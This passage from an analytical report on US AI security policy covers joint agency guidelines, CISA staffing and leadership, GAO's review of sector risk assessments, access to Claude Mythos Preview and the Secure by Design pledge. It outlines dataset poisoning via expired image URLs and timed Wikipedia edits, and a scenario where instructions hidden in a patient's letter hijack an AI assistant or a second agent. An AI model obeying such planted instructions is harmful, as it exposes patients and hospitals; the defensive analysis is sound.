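Its supply chain examples show how cheap an attack can be. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses. If the owner of an address lets it expire, someone else can buy it and replace the picture, and everyone who later downloads the dataset gets the replacement. The NSA and its partners report that roughly $1,000 is often enough to poison a dataset effectively, and that $60 is sometimes enough. To prevent this, the compiler of the list can publish a hash of each picture, so that anyone who downloads the dataset can discard pictures that no longer match.

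A related attack works on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times twice a month. An attacker can make false edits just before a page is copied, too late for volunteers to correct them. This could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, according to an industry analysis. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. For text and pictures gathered from the open web, where nobody reviews changes, they suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites.

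The hospital's vendor did not gather this kind of data, but the company that trained the general model it uses probably did. The agencies advise customers in the vendor's position to ask the model's developer for assurances about its data, ideally a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. Such a certificate would not cover compromises that nobody has detected. The agencies concede that filtering bad material out of web-scale data is still a research problem and that developers can only do their best.

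Drift occurs when the data a model receives comes to differ from its training data, for instance when patients start writing about a new disease. The agencies single out healthcare as needing continuous monitoring for drift. As a rule of thumb, they say that slow changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest tampering. This helps detect crude attacks, but the poisoned phrase would not affect performance until someone used it. The agencies' advice to search training data for unusual patterns is more useful against that attack.

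### Advice on industrial control systems

The third addition covers operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as power generation, water treatment and hospital ventilation, where a wrong AI output can move machinery. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December, nine agencies told operators to understand AI, consider whether to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. They reused the four stages of the 2023 guidelines but renamed the second "secure procurement or development" because most operators buy their AI.

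The most concrete advice is about connecting a model to the machinery. The agencies prefer that the control network push data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the network. They want a person to approve important actions, and they want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because the models produce plausible falsehoods.

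They also worked through a fictional case in which an operator wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The project must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve the equipment's overall effectiveness by 10%. Data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's capacity, and false alarms must be rare.

Unlike most of the advice in the series, these targets can be checked. But the success measures all concern maintenance, not security. The only risk mentioned in the example is that the operator might replace equipment too early, although a system that misses a real failure could do far more damage. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies do tell operators to learn how often a system misses problems and how often it raises false alarms.

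### From builders to operators

The intended readers changed over the series.

| Document | Signatories | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI system development, November 2023 | 23 agencies, 18 countries | Companies that build AI products |
| Deploying AI Systems Securely, April 2024 | 7 agencies, 5 countries | Organisations running AI systems that others developed |
| AI Data Security, May 2025 | 6 agencies, 4 countries | Organisations using AI in their operations |
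| Principles for operational technology, December 2025 | 9 agencies, 7 countries | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |

Only the first of the four guidelines is mainly for the companies that CISA wanted to take responsibility for security. The later three mostly tell customers how to protect themselves and what to demand of suppliers. This may reflect whom the agencies can influence. The NSA has authority over national security systems, and CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists those agencies among the intended readers of the data guidance. Large customers can pressure developers by refusing to buy, but a single hospital has much less influence.

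### The case for general advice

In *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), the technology news site SiliconANGLE called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-standing security advice. Much of the text fits that description, but the agencies had argued all along that AI developers were neglecting ordinary security practices, so repeating them was part of the purpose.

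The agencies also had reasons to keep the advice general. Attackers differ in skill and method, and a bank's fraud detector needs different protections from a hospital's letter reader, so the agencies told readers to weigh the advice against their own uses and threats. Detailed instructions would have gone out of date quickly. A list of approved filters would be obsolete by now, but the advice to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger is at least as useful for the agents of 2026 as it was for the chatbots of 2023. And 18 governments could probably agree on general advice more easily than on technical requirements.

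The guidelines don't include ways for readers to check their work. Each measure is worded as something the reader already does, such as "You treat logs as sensitive data", so a company can agree with it without producing any evidence. The agencies could have kept the measures general and still suggested evidence for each one. Germany's BSI had already written criteria for auditors in 2021. British officials and a European standards body later turned the guidelines into more formal requirements.

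The lack of priorities is a problem mainly for small companies. The guidelines have 17 headings, and managing technical debt has the same standing as modelling threats. A large developer can work on all of them, but a vendor with six engineers has to choose, and may choose the easiest. In 2024 the NSA and its partners picked out eight "particularly important measures", including strict access controls and protection of model weights, but did not rank them.

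### Gaps for systems of several agents

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 AI security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They expected an average of at least 2 on a three-point scale, but threats from agents' unpredictable behaviour averaged 1.231 and data leakage averaged 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

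These scores should be read with some caution. The researchers used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which a certified specialist reviewed. They kept only threats that differ from those facing a single model, so advice written for single systems was almost bound to score badly. It is also hard to see how the best framework reached 65.3% coverage overall when no framework covered a majority of any one category.

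The 2023 guidelines mostly assume one system with a provider and its users. If the vendor divided the assistant into an agent that reads letters and another that books appointments, an instruction hidden in a letter could reach the second agent in what looks like a normal request from the first. Restricting what each agent can do would limit the harm, but the guidelines give little advice on how far one agent should trust another. The agencies did not publish guidance devoted to agents until 2026.

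### Do developers follow the advice?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other contributors knew about the NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). The American Hospital Association posted the guidelines on its website two days after publication, so the advice also reached hospitals quickly. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show what anyone did with the advice.

Claire W wrote that the NCSC and CISA would review the guidelines regularly and welcomed feedback on how organisations had implemented them. But the guidelines created no register, reporting duty or audit, so the agencies would hear only from organisations that chose to get in touch, which are likely to be the more conscientious ones.

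Researchers often assume that practice lags behind the guidelines. Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, included the NCSC's guidelines in a history of the field and described a "huge gap" between guidelines for responsible AI and their implementation. They gave the gap as a reason for their survey but did not measure it, so their claim is better evidence of what researchers believe than of what developers do.

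CISA's experience with federal agencies gives reason to expect that developers will follow the joint guidelines unevenly. Most agencies missed the deadline in Directive 25-01, although it was compulsory and CISA tracked compliance. The joint guidelines are voluntary, and developers don't have to report on them. Counting the companies that restrict what their AI products can do would not show how much the guidelines mattered, since a company may do this because a customer insisted or because it had already been attacked.

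## 2024 to 2026: CISA's chief AI officer and the agency's capacity

CISA works mainly by giving advice, so it needs staff who know AI well enough to write guidance, try it on real systems and answer companies' questions. It promised in its 2023 roadmap to recruit and train such people, and in August 2024 it appointed a chief AI officer, who left six months later. Over the following year the agency lost about a third of its staff, shortly before AI models became good enough at hacking to alarm the banks and utilities that look to CISA for help.

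### What a chief AI officer does

Executive Order 14110 told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined the role that March. Every agency head had 60 days to name someone. Large departments had to choose from the most senior ranks of the civil service, though an existing official, such as the chief information officer, could fill the role if they had significant AI expertise. OMB listed 21 duties, which covered coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risks. At least 57 agencies had made an appointment by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

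President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the post. In April, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the earlier memo and gave agencies another 60 days to retain or name an officer. The new memo lists ten duties for the officer and puts more emphasis on adopting AI faster. Agencies must still tell OMB within 30 days if the post falls vacant.

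The officer has the most authority over "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its purpose, data and likely effects. The agency must stop using any system that does not meet these minimum practices. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing but cannot delegate that decision, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

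If a Veterans Affairs hospital bought the assistant that reads patients' letters, the assistant would probably count as high-impact, because its judgement of what is urgent helps decide whom a nurse calls first. If the vendor kept the model private, the department could test it by sending in sample letters and checking the answers. If the assistant did badly and nobody could correct it, the department would have to switch it off. The vendor could still sell it to private hospitals, and the department's chief AI officer would have no say in those sales.

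Both OMB memos exclude regulation of AI outside the government. A chief AI officer advises the head of one agency on that agency's own AI tools, and influences developers only as a customer does. The memos also exclude national security systems, which probably include some of the most consequential federal uses of AI.

### Lisa Einstein at CISA

CISA defined the chief AI officer's job more broadly than OMB did. When it announced Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer, it said the post would cover both the agency's own uses of AI and the safe development and adoption of AI by critical infrastructure owners.

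CISA had little internal AI use to govern. FedScoop's *CISA names Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer* listed a dozen uses from the agency's public inventory, many of them tools for sorting threat data or incident reports. The work with infrastructure owners mattered more to people outside the government, but the new title gave Einstein no new powers over those owners, so she had to rely on publications, meetings and persuasion.

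Einstein joined CISA in 2022 to run its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee and became senior adviser for AI in 2023. As senior adviser she led the work on the AI roadmap, according to Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein*, so her promotion to chief AI officer mostly formalized work she was already doing. The Department of Homeland Security had its own chief AI officer, and OMB's requirement could be met at the department level. CISA therefore probably did not have to create the post, which also made it easier to leave empty.

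CISA's chief AI officer resigned in February 2025, during the layoffs at the start of the second Trump administration. A person told Nextgov/FCW for *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025) that her departure was voluntary, and she had turned down the deferred resignation offered to her and other government employees. CISA had been about to hire roughly five more people for its AI team, but the layoffs and a hiring freeze stopped that. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" were still working on AI.

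CISA's chief AI officer post was still empty in May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. That month CISA did create another senior position, chief operating officer, and appointed Ryan Donaghy to it (Smith, 2026, *CISA Names Ryan Donaghy Chief Operating Officer*).

CISA does not appear to have named a new chief AI officer since. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026, lists the holder as "Unknown", as it does for several other departments, including the Department of Homeland Security, whose chief AI officer left in August. "Unknown" may sometimes mean that an official is doing the job without the title.

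It is hard to trace any particular failure to the chief AI officer vacancy. After Einstein left, CISA helped write the joint guidance on data in May 2025 and led the guidance on industrial control systems that December. The loss of planned hires for the wider AI team may have mattered more, because a few specialists can do work, such as testing products, that filling the chief's post alone would not provide.

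### The 2024 pilot

CISA had tested AI products while Einstein was senior adviser, in a pilot required by Executive Order 14110. The pilot ran from late 2023 to early 2024, and the department sent the results to the White House on 26 July 2024. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* describes it as a test of whether detection products that use AI find flaws more effectively than products that do not.

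The team required the task to have a clear, testable definition of accuracy and to fit into a service that CISA already offered. It focused on newer products, such as those built on large language models, and accepted only products available by the end of 2023. It then tested the tools both during real security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. Testing on a real network shows whether a tool works in messy conditions, but the flaws it misses can't be counted there because nobody knows how many the network contains.

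CISA concluded that AI was best used to supplement existing tools. In some cases analysts needed a lot of time to learn a product, and the gain was "negligible". Some products also behaved unpredictably in ways that were difficult to troubleshoot. Although the team had insisted on a measurable task, the public fact sheet gives no measurements, such as detection rates or false alarm counts, and doesn't state how many products were involved or how often the gain was negligible. It would therefore have been little help to a hospital deciding whether to buy such a tool.

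Those findings are now about an early generation of products. By July 2026 CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, to search the government's code for flaws. NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software* reports that, according to two people familiar with the work who spoke to Reuters, it had already found many. Reuters could not establish how serious the flaws were or how much code the team had searched.

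In 2026 the team was reading source code, whereas the pilot took place partly on live networks, and nobody has published a comparison with older tools. Even so, in two and a half years CISA went from doubting that AI products were worth the training time to relying on one for audits. Fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. In November 2026 Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* linked a series of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies to patches for flaws that AI had identified.

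### Seventeen risk assessments

The other test of capacity was an outside review of the sector risk assessments that the same executive order required within 90 days. CISA supplied the template and coordinated the work, and nine agencies wrote 17 assessments, covering the 16 sectors and election infrastructure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then examined all 17.

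For *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), GAO drew six activities from existing federal guidance on risk and checked them with outside experts and DHS. It rated an activity as "fully" addressed only if the assessment covered every element.

| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it, out of 17 | What the others lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Details such as sources or assumptions |
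| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Mostly the likelihood of each risk |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure combining likelihood with scale of harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 | One assessment did not address this |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | Seven did this in part, ten not at all |

For example, an assessment of healthcare might list AI that sorts patients' letters as a use, instructions hidden in those letters as a threat, and staff approval of outgoing messages as a precaution. If the assessment does not show which threats are likely and serious, a hospital that can afford only two precautions cannot tell which to choose. If it does not match precautions to threats, the hospital may pay for one that does not address its main problem.

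The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data about a technology that was still changing. Both reasons are fair. In January 2024 nobody had a long enough record of attacks on AI in power stations to calculate a probability. But no agency estimated likelihood, evaluated the level of risk or matched measures to risks, and these were the same activities missing from the template that most agencies said they had followed. Agencies could have made a rough ranking even without data, and CISA's revised template of August 2024 allowed percentages or rankings. GAO found that the revision still did not deal properly with likelihood.

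GAO checked only whether the assessments followed a sound method, so an assessment could pass all six checks and still miss the most important threat. But the review is good evidence about CISA's coordinating role, because a flaw in one template reached every sector.

The department accepted GAO's recommendation to correct the guidance and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. GAO still lists the recommendation as open, and by February 2026 the department had moved its estimate to 31 March 2027. Officials said a March 2025 executive order had paused the wider infrastructure policy for review. The annual AI assessments had by then lapsed with Executive Order 14110, although the agencies still have a general legal duty to assess risks to their sectors.

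### A third of the staff

The White House's fiscal year 2026 budget proposed cutting CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649. Staff were already leaving, with about 1,000 departing in the first months of Trump's second term, roughly 600 of them through a second buyout offer, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Nearly all of the agency's senior officials had left by mid-2025. The Department of Homeland Security also reportedly reassigned some staff to immigration enforcement.

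For the next fiscal year, the administration proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more full-time jobs. These were requests to Congress, so they show what the White House wanted more than what CISA had to spend, but staff and partners had to plan around them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Nick Andersen, then and now the acting director, told lawmakers in April 2026 that his resources were "more limited than I would like".

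The administration's stated reason was that CISA had strayed from its purpose. Officials accused it of censorship in its earlier work on misinformation, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Names Nick Andersen Acting Director* quotes a department official praising efforts to return it to its "core statutory mission." A person familiar with Trump's thinking gave Axios a more personal reason, saying that the president associates the agency with Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

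CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited more than a year, partly because a senator objected to a cancelled Coast Guard contract, and the White House withdrew the nomination on 27 April 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA* reports that the president chose Michael LoSapio, head of information security at the data analytics firm Palantir, on 9 November. LoSapio appears never to have worked in government. Senators questioned him that month about the cuts.

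Madhu Gottumukkala, previously South Dakota's chief information officer, was CISA's acting director for much of 2025 and until February 2026. In January 2026 Politico reported that he had uploaded sensitive government files to ChatGPT. Briefly's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* lists this among several damaging Politico stories, including one about a failed polygraph. Gottumukkala moved to another job at DHS that February, and a department official said he had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task".

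The ChatGPT story was embarrassing because CISA advises others on how to handle data around AI systems. It also fell within a chief AI officer's area. OMB's 2025 memo gave agencies 270 days, until the end of that December, to write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI. A chief AI officer might have warned the acting director or might have been overruled, but no public information shows which.

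### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting security flaws. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 companies and other organisations so that they could search their own systems for flaws first.

CISA was not among them. Axios reported on 21 April that the NSA was already using the model and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but a briefing would not let the agency use the model to look for flaws in federal software or find out for itself how much skill an attacker would need.

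Politics may partly explain why CISA lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and a judge blocked the label in March. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that several agencies had asked OMB whether they could use Mythos, and that OMB replied it was looking into the question. But the dispute cannot fully explain CISA's lack of access, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon and had access anyway. Axios could not establish whether the disarray inside CISA had slowed the agency down.

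CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the first organisations did, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House Office of the National Cyber Director had not yet given the agency clear rules for using the model, and Anthropic already had a successor, Mythos 5. The code audits that Reuters described were under way by July, so CISA began using the model fairly soon after getting full access.

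Anthropic chose who received the model, and the White House negotiated on behalf of the civilian agencies. CISA had no legal power to demand a copy. Full staffing would not have changed that, though it might have given CISA more people to press its case.

### A back seat in the White House response

The National Cyber Director's office led the government's response to Mythos. Andersen joined its early calls with technology companies but had little influence on the process, one source told Axios. Another described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". A draft of Executive Order 14409, which was signed in June, had CISA, the NSA and the White House help the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Until then, CISA had been the government's central source of warnings about flaws that attackers could exploit.

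In October the Federal Chief Information Security Officer Council set up a group on AI security governance, MeriTalk reported. That alone is weak evidence that CISA was demoted, because the council exists to coordinate agencies' security chiefs. The membership of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's task force on AI strategy, is stronger evidence, since GovCIO Media's account of the senior officials he named to it included nobody from CISA.

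Former officials thought this was a mistake. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, told Axios that the agency should help write the plan instead of waiting for "marching orders". Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and what industry was doing about them, but now lacked "the bench strength". Criticism also came from a Republican, Don Bacon, who chairs a House subcommittee on cyber issues. He said in May that the administration had weakened CISA and that Congress should expand it, according to MeriTalk.

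One source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to give threat intelligence to. This probably did more harm than any lost seat at a White House meeting, because an engineer who finds signs of an intrusion is much more likely to contact someone they have worked with than a general inbox. By November, many of CISA's long-standing partners in critical infrastructure no longer trusted it for guidance or help, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*.

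Andersen has defended a smaller range of work on its merits. In Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*, he argued for "ruthless prioritization". For example, he said CISA should care whether a large bank's bulk payment system keeps running, and much less about the branch two blocks away. TechCentral.ie reports that his leadership has generally earned respect from both parties. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, was more resigned, telling Axios that a back seat with a focus on cybersecurity was "probably the best that we can expect now".

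Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that CISA did much to secure critical infrastructure, and its record on AI partly supports their view. The pilot without published numbers and the incomplete risk template date from 2023 and 2024, when the agency had its full staff, a confirmed director and a president who wanted it to work on AI. More staff alone would not have corrected the template, since someone had to notice what was missing.

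But the doubters' case does not justify the cuts. An agency with enough staff can revise a weak method, as CISA had begun to do in August 2024. After the cuts and the policy review, that revision was two years behind schedule. The losses also hurt work that depends on individuals, such as knowing whom to call at a water company, and this work is the hardest to rebuild.

### Hiring again, and CISA 2030

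The administration changed course on staffing in the spring of 2026, about the time Mythos appeared. CISA planned to fill 329 "mission-critical" posts and expected to make about 180 provisional offers by the end of June. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the agency needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. In September, about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearance.

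On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, and was no longer subject to the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk. Members of Congress had heard at a hearing six days earlier that the agency was still nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level. If that figure includes the new hires, adding another 400 would leave CISA about 600 below that level. The White House did not say how many of the posts require AI knowledge.

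Recruiting may be slow for other reasons. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, has warned that former staff will hesitate to return after the government publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out. People with the skills to test AI models can also earn far more at the companies that build them.

CISA set out what the rebuilt agency is for in *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, published on 26 October 2026. ExecutiveGov summarises its three pillars:

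- **Defend** covers national cyber defence, including help for operators of industrial equipment, guidance on software security and the quick adoption of new defensive technology.
- **Harden** is about directing help to the infrastructure that matters most and keeping essential services running during an attack.
- **Prevail** concerns resilience, mainly emergency communications, exercises and the agency's ten regional offices.

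The strategy also commits CISA to finding and removing intruders in critical infrastructure before they act, whereas it had previously relied more on passive defence. None of the objectives in ExecutiveGov's summary specifically addresses AI developers or the security of AI models, which were central to the 2023 roadmap. The guidance on software security may still cover AI, and Andersen called on technology manufacturers, among others, "to act now".

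CISA gave itself 60 days, until Christmas 2026, to begin reviewing its services against the strategy. A plan for carrying out the strategy and tracking results is due in late April 2027, and a progress report is due in October 2027.

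## 2024 to 2025: the Secure by Design pledge, and why security comes late in product design

In 2024, while CISA was building up its AI staff, it tried to change how companies make software mainly by asking them to sign its Secure by Design pledge. On 8 May it announced that 68 companies had signed. Each agreed to work in good faith towards seven goals and to show measurable progress within a year of signing. The pledge covered all business software, including cloud services, so a company selling an AI assistant to hospitals could sign it.

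### Seven goals and no penalty

Customers and outside researchers can check progress on some of the goals themselves. For The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, the journalist Eric Geller asked several companies after six months what they had done. The table lists each goal with something a signer reported.

| Goal | What signers promised to work on | A signer's report after six months |
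|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | Getting more customers to use a second proof of identity | Nearly 700,000 Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers had enrolled for the first time |
| Default passwords | Shipping fewer products with a shared preset password | Okta, which sells login systems, had finished this goal |
| Classes of flaw | Removing a whole type of coding mistake at once | Microsoft had standardised its identity technology to prevent login errors |
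| Security patches | Getting customers to install more fixes | Fortinet had turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices |
| Disclosure policy | Publishing a way for researchers to report flaws | Okta had finished this goal |
| Vulnerability records | Publishing fuller entries on flaws, including the underlying mistake | Microsoft now published entries for critical flaws in its cloud services |
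| Evidence of intrusions | Giving customers the logs they need to investigate | Okta recorded more kinds of event, in more detail |

None of the goals concerns the model inside an AI product. A vendor could meet all seven and still sell the hospital an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a patient's letter. But the goals would help secure the software around the model, and with good logs the hospital might at least learn which records had leaked.

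CISA had wanted firmer commitments. Executives pushed back, and companies began to complain that the agency was trying to regulate software security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, was happy with how CISA took its feedback.

Companies face no penalty for breaking the pledge. CISA says in its *Secure by Design Progress Reports* that it neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that anyone has kept it. Lauren Zabierek, one of the officials in charge, told Government Technology that CISA hoped the public would put pressure on signers. Her colleague Jack Cable said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the agency would not remove companies that did nothing, because it planned a web page linking to everyone's progress reports, and a company without one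 would stand out.

### Who signed

The list grew to 248 companies in six months and, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), to about 300 by April 2025. Bright Defense, a company that sells security testing, reported in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) that the list had reached 367 by June 2026.

The Fast Mode (2024) reported that AWS, Google and IBM were among the first 68 companies to sign the pledge. Microsoft signed too, so the signers included the big cloud companies that run AI models for others. When CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* had 267 names, it also included Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and companies such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI that sell protection for AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known companies that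 train AI models, could have signed because they already sold their models to businesses.

Many of the other signers sell security products. Resilient Cyber's *A Digital Scouts Honor* pointed out that these firms gain when others spend more on security. There is nothing wrong with these firms signing, but including them makes the number of signers a poor guide to how many ordinary software makers had promised to change. Jon Clay of the security firm Trend Micro, itself a signer, told Geller that the signers were a very small fraction of the world's developers.

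### What the signers did

Cable said in autumn 2024 that about 15 companies had published concrete reports of measurable progress, and that the results had exceeded expectations. Some of the reports included useful numbers, such as Okta's statement that 91% of its customers' administrators used multifactor authentication and that it was aiming for 100%.

It is much harder to tell how many of these changes the pledge caused. Fortinet had met several goals before it signed, and Sophos already required multifactor authentication. On the day AWS joined, its head of security, Chris Betz, said the company was "well aligned" with the pledge. Microsoft was partway through a security programme it had started in 2023. Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, but thieves had used stolen passwords to raid its customers' accounts in 2024,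 which gave it another strong reason to do so.

*Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) gives some idea of what was happening without the pledge. It found that, of the 40 large companies in Germany's DAX share index, the number offering outsiders a way to report security flaws rose from 20 in 2023 to 37 by January 2025. Publishing a reporting policy is one of the pledge's seven goals, but the American pledge can't account for much of the rise in Germany, where new EU rules were on the way. If American signers improved at a similar rate, much of their improvement might also have happened without the pledge.

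By mid-2025 the deadline had passed for the 68 original signers, and CISA's progress page listed ten companies. Cable had counted 15 reports months earlier, so the page was incomplete. It also left out Sophos, which said in a report that July that it had made progress on all seven goals but had not fully achieved every one. Cable's idea that a missing report would expose a company that had fallen behind only works if someone keeps the page up to date.

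CISA also planned for a civil society organisation to judge the signers' progress, because Cable did not want the agency to be both "the convener and the arbiter". No such review appears to have been published. That leaves a few accounts that companies wrote about themselves, probably the companies with the most progress to report.

### The officials leave

Cable left CISA in January 2025. On 21 April Zabierek and Bob Lord, the two remaining senior advisers who led the programme, announced they were also leaving under the administration's deferred resignation offer. Bridget Bean, then acting director, said that CISA's approach to Secure by Design would "evolve" but that its commitment to the principles had not changed.

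Some observers doubted it. In March, the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the programme. One person close to the project told Cybersecurity Dive that companies would resist if CISA promoted the pledge again. In an article by CSO, a trade publication, a policy expert named Healey cited the saying that governments have carrots, sticks and sermons. He called Secure by Design largely sermons and expected them to stop.

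CISA's references to Secure by Design became rarer but did not stop. In December 2025 the agency still described it as one of its initiatives when releasing the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual list of common coding mistakes. MeriTalk reported that Andersen has counted helping manufacturers build secure products among the agency's duties. But Help Net Security's summary of the CISA 2030 strategy, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026), does not mention the pledge.

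The people who ran the programme kept working on software security outside government. Cable co-founded Corridor, which sells an AI platform for secure software development, while Lord and Zabierek joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, according to MeriTalk. Zabierek and Lord (2026), *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, announced their own nonprofit on 9 November 2026, which aims to measure the state of software security and change the incentives behind it.

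### Why old mistakes persist

A CISA review published in August 2026 found that 41.5% of the entries in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have used, came from types of mistake that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) adds that three of today's ten most common types already met a definition of "unforgivable" that MITRE, a research organisation, wrote in 2007.

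The catalog depends on what attackers choose to use, so it is not a fair sample of all software. But engineers have known for decades how to prevent many of these mistakes, so ignorance is a weak explanation. Zabierek and Lord blame incentives that reward speed to market over customers' safety.

The economic argument behind that view has four premises. The first three are that buyers cannot see how secure a product is, that its maker does not bear most of the cost of a breach, and that reaching the market early is profitable. If these are true, a sensible company will put security off. The fourth is that a flaw costs more to fix late than to design out. If that is also true, the delay wastes money as well as exposing customers.

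### Buyers cannot see how secure a product is

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, applied this to software security in 2001. A hospital can spend an afternoon comparing the summaries two AI assistants write, but it can't easily tell which assistant would resist a hostile letter, so it will probably choose based on price and summaries.

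Buyers knew about some security features, however, and went without them because makers charged extra. The State Department had paid for a premium tier of Microsoft's service with more detailed logs, and in 2023 it discovered Chinese hackers in its email through those logs. Customers on cheaper plans did not have them. One supporter quoted in CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge* accused vendors of turning login security and logs into "profit centers".

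Large buyers can also inspect a product to some extent by hiring testers or demanding audits. For other buyers, CISA published a list of questions called Secure by Demand in August 2024. A buyer might ask which classes of flaw the vendor has eliminated, or whether the basic price includes security logs. But the vendor supplies the answers, and two vendors may measure the same thing differently. The premise that buyers can't judge a product's security seems right for most buyers and for the quality of code and models, but it is too strong for all security.

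### Customers pay for most breaches

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at around $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. No attacker was involved, but software contracts commonly set similar limits on what a maker owes after a breach.

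Customers also do much of the repair work. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were already using, up from 32, and fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, according to Verizon figures cited in GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). GitLab sells tools to speed up patching. Still, the delay results from the maker's mistake, and the burden it puts on customers does not appear in the maker's accounts.

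There are two good objections. The first is that insecure products do damage their makers' reputations. After severe public criticism of its security, Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the problem for 11 months. But few companies attract that much scrutiny, and a vendor with a dozen hospitals for customers might attract none. The second is that a contractual cap on liability may not always hold. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta's claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike to go ahead.

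The other objection is that customers are often also at fault. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, began at a remote login where the company had not required a second proof of identity. The attack cost its parent company, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion. If software makers paid for every breach, operators would have less reason to switch protections on. This is a reason to share the cost, and also to have makers switch the protections on before delivery, as CISA asked them to do in 2023.

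### Being early pays

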